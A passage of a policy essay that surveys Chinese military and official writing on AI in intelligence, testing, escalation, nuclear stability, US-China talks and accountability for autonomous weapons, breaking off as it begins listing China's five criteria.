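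Another remedy is to supply the model with current information. In a 2024 article, Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing compared large models to encyclopedias and argued that such models could not replace up-to-date intelligence. Two months later, a research academy belonging to the state arms maker Norinco applied for a patent on an intelligence model that would have a database updated in real time and some training data checked by military specialists. Haver (2025) describes this patent and several others in *Artificial Eyes*, written for Recorded Future, an American company that studies security threats. Patents are good evidence of which problems engineers are working on, but they do not show that a design works.

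In a 2023 article that Haver summarizes, Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences discussed using generative AI to study foreign military technology. They feared that rivals would use generative AI to forge technical documents. They also noted that the most useful material for training a Chinese model might be secret and so hard to use.

Tang and colleagues recommended introducing the technology gradually, evaluating the results and having people and AI take turns working on each problem. They also wanted software to trace every statement to its source. This would catch invented facts, since they would have no source, but it would miss false claims taken from a forged document.

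In *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, other researchers from the same academy expect ChatGPT-like tools to bring large gains to command systems but warn that the tools' limits could have catastrophic consequences. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) surveys the challenges of using large models in the military and includes "human in the loop" among its five key terms.

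A person in the loop may not help if the software controls what that person sees. PLA news articles warn of "information cocoons", a term the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized for hearing only what one chooses to hear. For example, a program might rank 500 intelligence reports a day and show an officer the top 20. If the officer opens the ones about landing craft, the program may show more of those, and the officer may never see a report about mines. The officer would then have a distorted picture even if every report were accurate.

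Tang and colleagues hoped for the opposite effect, suggesting that generative AI could broaden analysts' thinking by proposing varied scenarios and could check their conclusions for bias. The same model could have either effect, depending on whether its designers ask it to find what the user wants or what the user has missed.

Political pressure favors training models on Chinese sources. In 2024, researchers at a Chinese police university warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. But Haver sees a danger that a model trained on ideologically biased Chinese analysis would repeat the bias. Such a model might strengthen a reported tendency of China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners, which could contribute to an overreaction in a crisis.

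The PLA is trying the technology despite these worries. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by late May Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defense industry procurement records. Some of the references are to the same documents, and the records do not show whether the models were for intelligence work. One contractor lists the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the customers for its intelligence model.

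Contractors have an incentive to exaggerate. The company DataExa said in 2023 that it had built China's first large military model, and it claims the model has more than 70 military uses. Sun wrote in an article submitted in September 2025 that large models for military command had not yet made a real breakthrough. His article mostly compiles other people's arguments, many from PLA Daily, so it is better evidence of what military writers were saying than of what laboratories had achieved. But he was promoting military AI and had little reason to play down a success.

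Haver argues that the outcome depends on whether the PLA assesses its own experiments accurately. In the worst of several scenarios, the experiments go badly, but the PLA mistakes the results for success and uses the models widely. National pride could make that mistake more likely. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes DeepSeek's success as both a technical achievement and a political one in "algorithmic sovereignty". An officer may hesitate to report that a DeepSeek model performed badly.

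### Weak standards

Many of the authors Bresnick read say that the PLA lacks common standards for data, deep learning and intelligent weapons. Different organizations therefore develop equipment such as uncrewed boats and submarines in what one article calls "scattered and chaotic conditions".

Small inconsistencies in data can cause large errors when software combines reports automatically. Suppose one drone records Beijing time and another records universal time, which is eight hours behind. If a program treated the two clocks as the same, it could misplace a ship traveling at 20 knots by almost 300 kilometers, or show one ship as two. A human analyst would probably notice the mistake, but an automated system might act on it first.

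Chinese authors recommend shared standards for algorithms, data and networks, interchangeable parts, and organizations to write the rules. Some draw a lesson from the United States, saying its military delayed expanding its unmanned forces while it worked on making existing systems operate together. Those who propose standardization tend to overlook that equipment built from the same parts shares the same flaws.

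Chinese engineers have done some work on the problem since 2022. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on standard measurement methods and another on a platform for sharing equipment test data more widely. Sun still calls for standard interfaces between logistics systems, but the complaint may be old, since he cites a 2020 article on the same subject.

### Testing and evaluation

Testing could reveal many of these failures before a war, and the writers in Bresnick's sample generally agree that it is essential. They say it is hard because tests are expensive and can be dangerous, the PLA lacks standards for them, and experts do not know how to measure a weapon's intelligence. Above all, nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

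The number of situations to test grows very quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions, such as weather, sea state and jamming, with five settings each, give almost 10 million combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years.

Engineers can test a sample instead. If a weapon passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But this holds only for conditions like those in the tests. An enemy will look for other conditions, and a weapon with a backdoor could pass all 3,000 tests.

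Some Chinese authors want standard datasets for evaluating missiles that use AI, so that different designs face the same test. This would make comparisons fairer, but manufacturers might tune their missiles to the known data. Keeping part of each dataset secret and replacing that part regularly would reduce the problem. The data should also contain a realistic share of objects that are not targets.

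Others call for dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment and better simulations. They also want everyone who contributes to a weapon, from component makers to the troops who will use it, to test their part before anyone connects it to the rest. The whole system then needs its own tests. For example, a drone that always turns left to avoid a collision may be safe on its own, but a hundred of them could end up circling one another.

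In July 2026, Xi called for rigorous testing and evaluation under combat-oriented conditions. The shared platform for test data and the Army Research Institute's framework for grading vulnerabilities would both help with this. However, both are research proposals, so they do not establish which tests a weapon must pass before troops receive it.

Intelligentized warfare, as the theory describes it, would also make testing harder. Sheng Fei and coauthors expect the side that updates its algorithms fastest during combat to have the advantage. Each update can introduce errors, so a careful army would test it before use. If a full test took three weeks and the enemy changed its decoys every week, the PLA would have to use either an outdated model or an untested one.

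## How AI could start or widen a war

If a program mistook a ferry for a destroyer during a crisis, the error could start a war. Some of the Chinese specialists Bresnick read worried that untrustworthy AI would set off or escalate conflicts. Other Chinese authors worry that governments may use force sooner if they have cheap, fast machines, even when the weapons work as intended.

### Five risks in a PLA Daily essay

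*Controlling the Risks of Intelligentization*, a short essay by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (PLA Daily, May 7, 2020), names five main risks: competition, reliability, autonomy, diversification and proliferation. Competition pushes countries to field AI before it is ready. Autonomy weakens human supervision and gives each side a reason to attack first. Diversification, meaning a growing variety of unmanned and software weapons, makes war cheaper and an opponent's intentions harder to read.

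Xu and Yang add two reasons to the usual argument that war is too complex for AI to be reliable. When several armies use AI systems on one battlefield, the systems become part of each other's surroundings and may clash in ways that make all of them more fragile. Each army will also try to break into the others' systems and corrupt their data.

Some Chinese military writers worry about proliferation because AI is mostly software that civilian companies keep improving, which makes it harder for governments to track than other sensitive technologies. Xu and Yang compare the spread of AI weapons over global networks to the spread of radioactive material, and they expect terrorist attacks with unmanned equipment to become harder to predict. The comparison understates one difficulty, because software, unlike radioactive material, can be copied. In a 2019 essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania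 noted that the Islamic State group was already using drones to scout and to carry explosives. A terrorist attack with drones could also draw countries into war if the victim blamed the wrong government.

Despite its title, the essay proposes no way to control any of the five risks. It gives two authors' opinion, and its publication shows only that officers could discuss these dangers openly in the PLA's main newspaper.

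### Cheap machines and the decision to fight

Xu and Yang expect cheap swarms and low casualties to change the balance of costs and benefits in war and greatly lower the threshold for starting one. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found the same argument in other Chinese articles from the period. Some of the Chinese authors added that cheap robots could help weak countries "even the odds" against strong ones, which might make the weak more willing to fight.

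A government that would not risk 500 soldiers to seize a disputed island might risk 500 drones. Its people could still die, however, if the other side responded by sinking the ship that launched the drones. The argument that drones make governments more willing to fight is therefore stronger for the first clash than for the war that might follow.

Unmanned machines can also make a clash easier to stop. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That would have been harder to justify if Iran had killed a crew. One case proves little, but it suggests drones could make small clashes more common but less dangerous.

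A few Chinese authors expect AI to discourage war. They compare the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons and argue that societies are now so closely connected that governments will have to limit the damage. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite an article by Zhao and Zhang for both this view and the view that cheap robots make war more likely. The article probably describes two opposing pressures without settling which is stronger.

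Xu and Yang add that an opponent may misread what a machine is doing. Autonomous underwater drones, aircraft and software make it harder to tell reconnaissance from attack. An underwater drone near a naval base might be mapping the seabed, listening for submarines or carrying explosives, and it has no crew that the base could radio to ask.

### The reward for striking first

Xu and Yang imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war breaks out, AI identifies targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans fast, precise attacks on them. The enemy has less time to respond, so each side becomes much more inclined to attack first. Xu and Yang consider this a serious threat to strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or engage in an arms race.

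A war can start even if neither side wants one. If country A thinks country B might attack, A has a reason to attack first. B can guess this, which gives B a reason to attack even sooner.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers who see the same speed as an advantage. Chong Zhiqiang called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Li Minghai expected unmanned systems to make operations more "daring and risky". Wang Ronghui pointed out that autonomous weapons can hide over a wide area before a war and then attack by surprise.

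These writers and Xu and Yang largely agree about the effects of speed, but the enthusiasts concentrate on the side that strikes first. Speed would be an advantage if the PLA alone could attack this quickly, but if the United States can do so too, PLA commanders also have to fear being second. Wang's hidden weapons illustrate the problem. Suppose one side has placed 50 armed robots on the seabed outside an enemy port, and the enemy finds 10 of them. The enemy will start looking for more, and the owner will have to use the other 40 soon or risk losing them.

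Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that the PLA may try to gain a first-mover advantage over the United States during an armed conflict. They connect this with the PLA's military strategy, "active defense", which they say has a strong offensive component that includes first strikes and possibly preemption. Wanting to strike first once fighting has begun is not evidence of a plan to start a war, although the difference may be hard to see in a crisis. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no Chinese discussion of how a first strike might escalate. Xu and Yang's essay appeared during the period surveyed but used neither of the survey's search phrases.

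Software could also make a first strike look safer than it is. In an article on the same newspaper page as Xu and Yang's essay, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang warned against using war games to predict results. They wrote that even the average of many simulated battles may be far from what happens, because chance plays such a large part in war. They counted the rehearsal for Pearl Harbor among history's most famous successful war games. Japan's 1941 attack went largely as planned, but Japan lost the war that followed.

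### When the fighting outruns the politicians

Xu and Yang fear that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level, from tactics to strategic decisions. Leaders who want to limit a conflict might then act too late.

Suppose Chinese and American drone groups meet over disputed water, each with permission to return fire. A drone malfunctions and shoots. If each exchange of fire takes two minutes and leaders need 40 minutes to assemble and agree on a response, 20 exchanges will take place before anyone in either capital gives an order. Each exchange may follow rules that commanders approved beforehand, even though no leader chose the result.

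Financial markets have had a similar problem. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push the main American stock index down by about 9 percent in minutes. A five-second automatic pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. An exchange can make all its traders pause, but nobody can impose a pause on two opposing armed forces.

Each military could still build a pause into its own rules. For example, a swarm might defend itself once and then withdraw until a commander gave a new order. Withdrawing would be a small disadvantage on a patrol but a serious one in a major battle, so the rule is more useful for preventing a war than for fighting one. For China, the danger remains hypothetical as long as the PLA's swarms are under development.

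### Acting on a false alarm

For a false alarm to start a war, a system has to report an attack that isn't happening, someone has to believe it, and forces have to act before anyone discovers the mistake. Poor data and enemy deception make a false report more likely, and greater speed leaves less time to catch the error.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov relied on knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the system did not have.

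AI could have helped Petrov by comparing the satellite's report with radar data and pictures of the clouds. Kania thinks better early warning could be stabilizing, because China might become more confident that it could respond to a nuclear attack. But AI could also hide conflicting sensor readings. If software combined five uncertain reports into a single estimate of 97 percent, an officer might never learn that two sensors had detected nothing.

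Kania also warns that a mistake in software that controls no weapons, such as a program that summarizes intelligence or advises commanders, could lead a government to misjudge its opponent. Zhu Qichao, a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology, has likewise warned of the risks of greater speed, greater precision and possible errors.

### The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

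Xu and Yang write that countries will take obvious risks with immature AI because no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose countries A and B must each choose between fully testing a new AI weapon and fielding it early. Xu and Yang give no figures, but the rankings below follow from the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, where 4 is the best result and 1 the worst. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

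| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fields early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests its weapon, A gets 4 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If B fields early, A gets 2 by fielding early and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by fielding early whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both field early and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested.

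Each country would gain from restraint if haste did it more harm. Suppose the numbers are amounts, and both governments discover that an immature weapon sets its owner back 1.5 points more than they had thought, because it has accidents or fails in battle. Fielding early would then bring 2.5 against a cautious rival and 0.5 against a hasty one. Testing would still bring 3 and 1, so each country would test even without an agreement. One obstacle is that a government may ignore the harm to the other side if an accident starts a war.

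A smaller change in the payoffs would make A's best choice depend on whether it trusted B to test. If being the only country with an immature weapon were worth 2.5 instead of 4, A would do best by testing if B tested and by fielding early if B did. A would therefore need to be more than two-thirds sure that B was testing before testing became its better choice. Inspections or exchanges of test results could provide that confidence.

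Restraint can also be the better choice with the original numbers if the countries face the same decision repeatedly. A country that cheats gains one point in the first round, then loses one in every later round because its rival stops cooperating. Cheating is not worthwhile if the country values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, that threshold rises from 50 percent to about 71 percent.

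Kania points out that AI often improves existing weapons in ways outsiders cannot see. A drone looks the same before and after an update that lets it choose its own targets. Governments may therefore overestimate their rivals and respond by investing more. Kania fears that competition between China and the United States could lead both to compromise on safety.

The United States and China have reacted to each other. In Kania's account, American officials began the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a military lead partly through autonomous systems, because they feared that China and Russia were catching up. PLA strategists studied the plan closely, and it intensified China's own efforts. AlphaGo's success and early American work on an AI strategy added to Beijing's fear of falling behind. China's 2017 national AI plan then strengthened calls in the United States for a national strategy.

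This history is good evidence of rivalry in investment and planning but little evidence of whether either military has skipped safety tests. Kania also considers "arms race" an incomplete description, because AI has many uses. Competing to predict demand for spare parts, for example, does not threaten the other army the way hidden missiles do.

The PLA has its own reasons to be careful, since an immature weapon may fail when its troops need it. Xi has called for rigorous testing, but PLA Daily has also urged faster adoption of AI. Both make sense for a military that wants working weapons soon, and commanders will have to decide how to balance testing against speed.

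Shi Haiming and colleagues (2024) attribute the danger to a "hegemonic" power. By their explanation, only that power would have to change its behavior to reduce the danger, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each country has a reason to hurry regardless of its character. If each government blames the other in this way, neither has a reason to slow down first.

### Can mutual vulnerability keep the peace?

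Jia and Wang reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Xu and Yang. They argue that AI will strengthen deterrence between China and the United States and make war less likely.

Jia and Wang argue that modern forces depend on airfields, carriers and other key points. Each country can hit the other's with conventional weapons, and neither can reliably defend its own. A war would therefore leave both militaries unable to fight effectively, a loss they think neither government would accept. They admit that this balance is less stable than nuclear deterrence has been since the 1960s.

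AI would strengthen the balance because it improves attacks more than it protects targets. Swarms could find and hit key points more efficiently, but a great power would still need airfields and carriers to cover long distances, and large radars to detect distant objects. Each side could do more damage to the other, so each would have more reason to avoid a war.

The weak point is the assumption that the victim of a first strike could still do comparable damage in return. In a simple model, an attack at full strength destroys a fixed share of the enemy's forces. The victim then strikes back with the forces it has left and does proportionally less damage.

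| Share destroyed by a full-strength attack | Victim's losses | Attacker's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 16 percent |

As the weapons improve from 30 to 50 percent, both sides lose more, which supports Jia and Wang's argument. From 50 to 80 percent, the attacker's losses fall because the victim has little left to fire. In that range, better weapons make war more terrible for the side that waits but less terrible for the side that strikes first, as Xu and Yang fear. Jia and Wang dismiss the theory of an attack-defense balance as outdated and do not work out what each side would gain by striking first.

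The model leaves out much that could still deter an attacker, including allies, trade and the possibility of nuclear war. But it shows that deterrence depends on how much of the victim's force survives. If the victim could strike back at full strength, an attacker with 80 percent weapons would lose 80 percent of its own force.

Jia and Wang suggest that swarms might eventually make this possible. A scattered swarm could survive the destruction of its headquarters and keep fighting without support, attacking whatever targets remained, including civilian infrastructure. They treat this as a distant prospect and acknowledge that ethics and the risk of escalation might prevent it. It would also create a new danger, because commanders may no longer be able to call off a swarm that can fight without them.

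### Finding and destroying a nuclear arsenal

Jia and Wang's case is stronger for nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is stable when each country could survive a nuclear attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. To upset it, AI would have to help one side destroy nearly all of the other's weapons or shoot down those launched in retaliation.

They explain why each step is hard:

- AI can only interpret what sensors detect, and an opponent can hide its forces or plant false signals.
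- Drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened missile silos.
- Mobile launchers can shelter in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and a limited number of underwater drones cannot find every missile submarine in the ocean.
- Warheads travel too fast for drones to intercept them after the early part of their flight, and hypersonic weapons are harder still to stop because they can maneuver.

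Even a very effective attack would probably leave some mobile launchers intact. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, about five launchers will survive on average, and the attacker has only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 percent chance against each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 37 percent, and a government would be unlikely to accept those odds. The attacker's prospects would improve if one discovery, such as a flaw in the launchers' radio system, exposed many of them at once.

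Fear of an attack can be destabilizing even when the attack would fail. A government with a small arsenal may overestimate the enemy's AI because it cannot see how good the software is. Jia and Wang cite an estimate that China had 290 warheads in 2019 and the United States 6,185, and they take China's small number as a sign that Beijing trusted its weapons to survive. China has at least doubled its stockpile since then. The larger arsenal is harder to destroy, but the growth suggests that Chinese leaders were less satisfied with the old one than Jia and Wang thought.

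Jia and Wang concede that a country losing its conventional advantage might take chances with nuclear threats to make up for it, and that a conventional campaign could threaten nuclear forces by accident. For the second risk, they quote the Chinese scholars Zhao Tong and Li Bin on underwater drones. If the United States sent drones to hunt Chinese attack submarines, they could also threaten the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. China might respond forcefully to protect its deterrent, and Washington might see that as a provocation.

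This is a more plausible path to nuclear war than a deliberate attempt to destroy an arsenal, because neither side has to believe it can win. It also weakens the distinction Jia and Wang draw between conventional and nuclear weapons, since the drones they say strengthen conventional deterrence could also undermine nuclear stability.

### AI in nuclear command

In nuclear command, AI could watch for incoming missiles, assess whether a warning is real, recommend a response or transmit orders. A rule that reserves the final decision for a person covers only one step in this process. Even if only a country's leaders may order a launch, they could still order one because of a false warning from software that missiles are on the way.

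Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that he expected China to hesitate before using AI for strategic or political decisions. He reasoned that the technology was immature and that Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, especially over nuclear weapons. Improvements in AI have weakened the first reason but not the second, because a party that distrusts its generals has little reason to hand control of nuclear weapons to software.

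Stokes expected China to use AI sooner for disrupting an enemy's command and communications. He described a PLA concept of attacking the satellites, computer networks and other links that connect American forces. Some American satellites serve both conventional forces and nuclear warning. American officials could therefore mistake an attack meant to slow a fleet for an attempt to disable their warning systems before a nuclear strike, even if people, not AI, controlled all of China's nuclear weapons.

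Kania cites reports of a project to give commanders of China's nuclear-powered submarines an AI assistant to reduce their workload. It might help interpret sonar signals, for example. If it falsely reported that an enemy submarine was close behind, it could influence what a frightened crew did next, even though it would not launch weapons itself.

AI warning can calm a crisis or make it worse, depending in part on a country's launch policy. Jia and Wang argue that a country sure of its ability to retaliate does not need to launch on warning, that is, to fire before enemy missiles land. Its leaders can wait to see whether the attack is real. If China used better warning to prepare for a faster response, its leaders would have less time to find out.

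### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made the clearest commitment on nuclear weapons, agreeing on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The promise was probably easy to make, because neither leader had a strong reason to give up that control. Its wording does not cover the use of AI in warning systems, advice to leaders or conventional attacks that might lead to nuclear war.

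China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, undermine trust and escalate conflicts. The official view is therefore closer to Xu and Yang's than to Jia and Wang's.

Talks advanced when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government added in its account that "AI must be kept under human control."

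The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called the subject AI and put the exchange "in November 2026". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

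Lonergan describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, without enforcement or verification, that make rivals more transparent to each other. A channel could help with a false alarm or a runaway clash, because one government could tell the other that a drone had malfunctioned. It would do much less about the arms race, since neither country could check whether the other was testing its weapons.

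Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

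Bessent's descriptions vary in scope. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first wording would cover a single drone's choice of target. The last wording would allow a general to approve an operation at the start and leave every later decision to machines. It would also exclude small clashes, where an accidental war would probably begin.

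The wider relationship between the United States and China remains tense. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China. Analysts in Channel NewsAsia's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions among the strains that could test the improved relations.

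An incident channel also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The balloon had drifted across the United States for days, but a clash between drones might leave the two governments only minutes to talk. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

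## Killing, responsibility and China's position on rules

AI could kill the wrong people even in a war that governments started on purpose and kept under control. Chinese military writers have discussed this danger since at least 2018, and some want international rules. In April 2018 China's diplomats proposed a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined those weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army is likely to want.

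### Three worries about killing by machine

Ethics gets less attention in Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare than command or data. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found ethical concerns in 11 of their 52 articles (21 percent), far fewer than the number that discussed human-machine teaming. The article they cite most often on ethics is *An Ethical Review of Intelligent Warfare* (Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang, 2018). The Chinese authors worry mainly that machines will kill indiscriminately, that people will become numb to killing, and that it will be unclear who is to blame.

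The worry about indiscriminate killing rests on international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires an army to take all feasible steps to check its targets and spare civilians.

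Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang doubt that intelligent weapons can tell civilians from soldiers. Like other authors, including Yuan Yi and Zhang Fengbo, they write that machines have no compassion, regret or guilt. They fear that such weapons could therefore cause unnecessary suffering and fail to give wounded and captured people the humane treatment the law requires.

Better cameras and models would help a weapon recognize a uniform, but the weapon would also have to recognize surrender. The law forbids shooting a soldier who has dropped a rifle and raised both hands, even though that soldier is still in uniform. An enemy who learned how the weapon recognizes surrender could fake it.

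The argument about emotion is weaker. Soldiers sometimes spare people out of pity, but they also kill prisoners out of anger and shoot civilians out of fear, and a machine feels none of these emotions. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to UN talks in Geneva, is more hopeful and says military AI should help to reduce casualties among fighters and protect civilians.

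Two other Chinese authors, Chen and Li, claimed that civilians made up a third of the people killed in recent American drone strikes abroad. They argued that such killings had been hard to restrain with existing rules and ethical principles. But people flew those drones and approved the strikes. If the figure is right, human control often fails to protect civilians, which is a problem for authors who propose keeping a person in the loop as the remedy.

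Zhao and Zhang, and Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu in a 2020 article, worry that operators will grow numb and treat unmanned warfare as a video game. Both pairs refer to research in which people became bolder and more violent in virtual worlds, where they could not feel the fear or pain of death. Wu and Qiao called their subject an "ethical black hole".

Behavior in virtual worlds is indirect evidence about war. American drone crews often watched a person for days before a strike and saw the result on video, and some of them suffered psychological trauma. Numbness seems more likely when the operator sees less. A crew that follows one man for a week may see him play with his children, while an officer who approves 200 targets from a list sees only coordinates. Automation may therefore do more than distance to make killing feel unreal.

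### Who is to blame for one wrongful strike

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy truck-mounted missile launchers. The drone searches 100 square kilometers for two hours and chooses its own targets. Before each attack it alerts an operator, who has 20 seconds to cancel. The drone mistakes a water tanker for a launcher and kills the driver and two passengers.

Zhao and Zhang list the people who might be responsible for such a mistake: controllers, arms dealers, programmers, purchasers, field commanders and maintainers. The table shows the part each of them plays in the imaginary strike.

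| Person | Contribution to the mistake | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Trained the drone on very few pictures of water tankers | The army never said it would use the drone near farms |
| Arms dealer | Sold the drone without a test on dusty roads | The contract did not require one |
| Purchaser | Accepted the manufacturer's test results | The results met the official standard |
| Maintainer | Missed a scratch on the camera lens | The drone passed its preflight check |
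| Field commander | Included a farm road in the search area | Intelligence had reported launchers there |
| Operator | Did not cancel the attack | Another alert arrived at the same moment |

The passengers might have lived if any one of the six had acted differently, but each defense is plausible. Wu and Qiao warn that dividing responsibility among so many people may weaken everyone's sense of guilt. Zhao and Zhang's list also includes the weapon itself, but punishing a drone would neither deter other drones nor compensate the families.

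In a January 2018 article on the law, Chen Cong proposed a way to assign liability. If a system has to act so quickly that people leave the decision to it, as in some air defense, the developer would be liable. If people make the decisions while working in a team with machines, they would be responsible for the consequences of human error. If AI only supplies data, simulations and predictions, the commander would be responsible.

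The drone fits none of these cases neatly, because it makes the decision but a person can cancel it. Chen's scheme would also give a commander who wanted to avoid blame a reason to choose more autonomy. Suppose the drone has one setting in which it recommends targets and waits for the commander's approval, and another in which it attacks without approval. Switching from the first to the second would move liability from the commander to the developer, even though the same commander had sent the same drone to the same road.

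The scheme may also leave no individual liable. If the operator acted reasonably in the 20 seconds available, the mistake counts as a machine error rather than a human one. Criminal law would often give the same result, since most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness, and a programmer who collected too few pictures of tankers probably had neither. The government would still be responsible for what its armed forces did and could owe compensation. But individual liability matters because fear of punishment helps make people careful.

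The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called on countries to treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility", set up ways to hold people accountable and train operators. This general principle rules out blaming the drone but does not settle which of the six people should answer for the strike. PLA writers who defend the commander's authority usually name the commander.

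### The remedies Chinese authors and officials propose

Most of the authors want some human control over weapons, which helps only if the operator has time to check each target. Engineers can also build limits into a weapon. They could require the drone to confirm each target with a second sensor, or to return to base if it lost contact with the operator. In the 2021 position paper, China's government wrote that weapons "must be under human control" and that countries must try to ensure people can suspend them at any time. It also asked countries to build in interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life and to avoid using technology too early if it could have serious consequences.

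Such limits work well when engineers can express them as distances, times or types of target. Proportionality is harder to program. An attack that is likely to kill two civilians may be lawful if it destroys a launcher about to fire at a city, and unlawful if the launcher is broken. A fixed limit of two deaths would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

Another safeguard is legal review before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. China is a party to the protocol, but it reveals very little about its reviews, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum. Other major powers are similarly secretive. Frequent software updates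 make these reviews harder, because lawyers who approve a drone in March may know nothing about the target-recognition model it receives in June.

Several of the Chinese authors consider existing international rules inadequate for intelligentized warfare. Most of them call for new standards without saying what the standards should contain or how to enforce them. Yuan Yi was more specific in PLA Daily in October 2019, arguing that the major powers should take the lead because they are the main developers and users of autonomous weapons. Yuan wanted one of these powers to promise first not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively, but did not say which one.

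Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, made related proposals in December 2020 with John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution. They recommended criteria for assigning accountability, some degree of human control and definitions of different classes of autonomous weapons. Fu also wanted official negotiations between China and the United States. These are the views of individuals. Yuan's proposal goes well beyond anything China's government has offered, because it would restrict development as well as use.

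### How China's official position developed

China has set out its position on autonomous weapons mainly at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. This UN treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and later set up a group of government experts on the subject.

In a December 2016 paper, China supported a legally binding agreement like the convention's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows others, such as those that measure distance. China's April 2018 paper left out the call for an agreement and introduced a narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. But a few days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a ban. Kania (2018) traces these changes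 in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

China's April proposal covered only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, not their development or production, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Kania points out that on the day the delegation announced the proposal, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

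The contest did not contradict the proposal, because a ban on use would let a country build such weapons and keep them ready. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had the same weakness. It banned using chemical weapons in war but not possessing them, and several members kept large stockpiles for decades.

China added a second category in its August 2022 paper, proposing to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would choose how to regulate them.

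### The five criteria

China's definition of an unacceptable weapon has five parts, almost unchanged since 2018:

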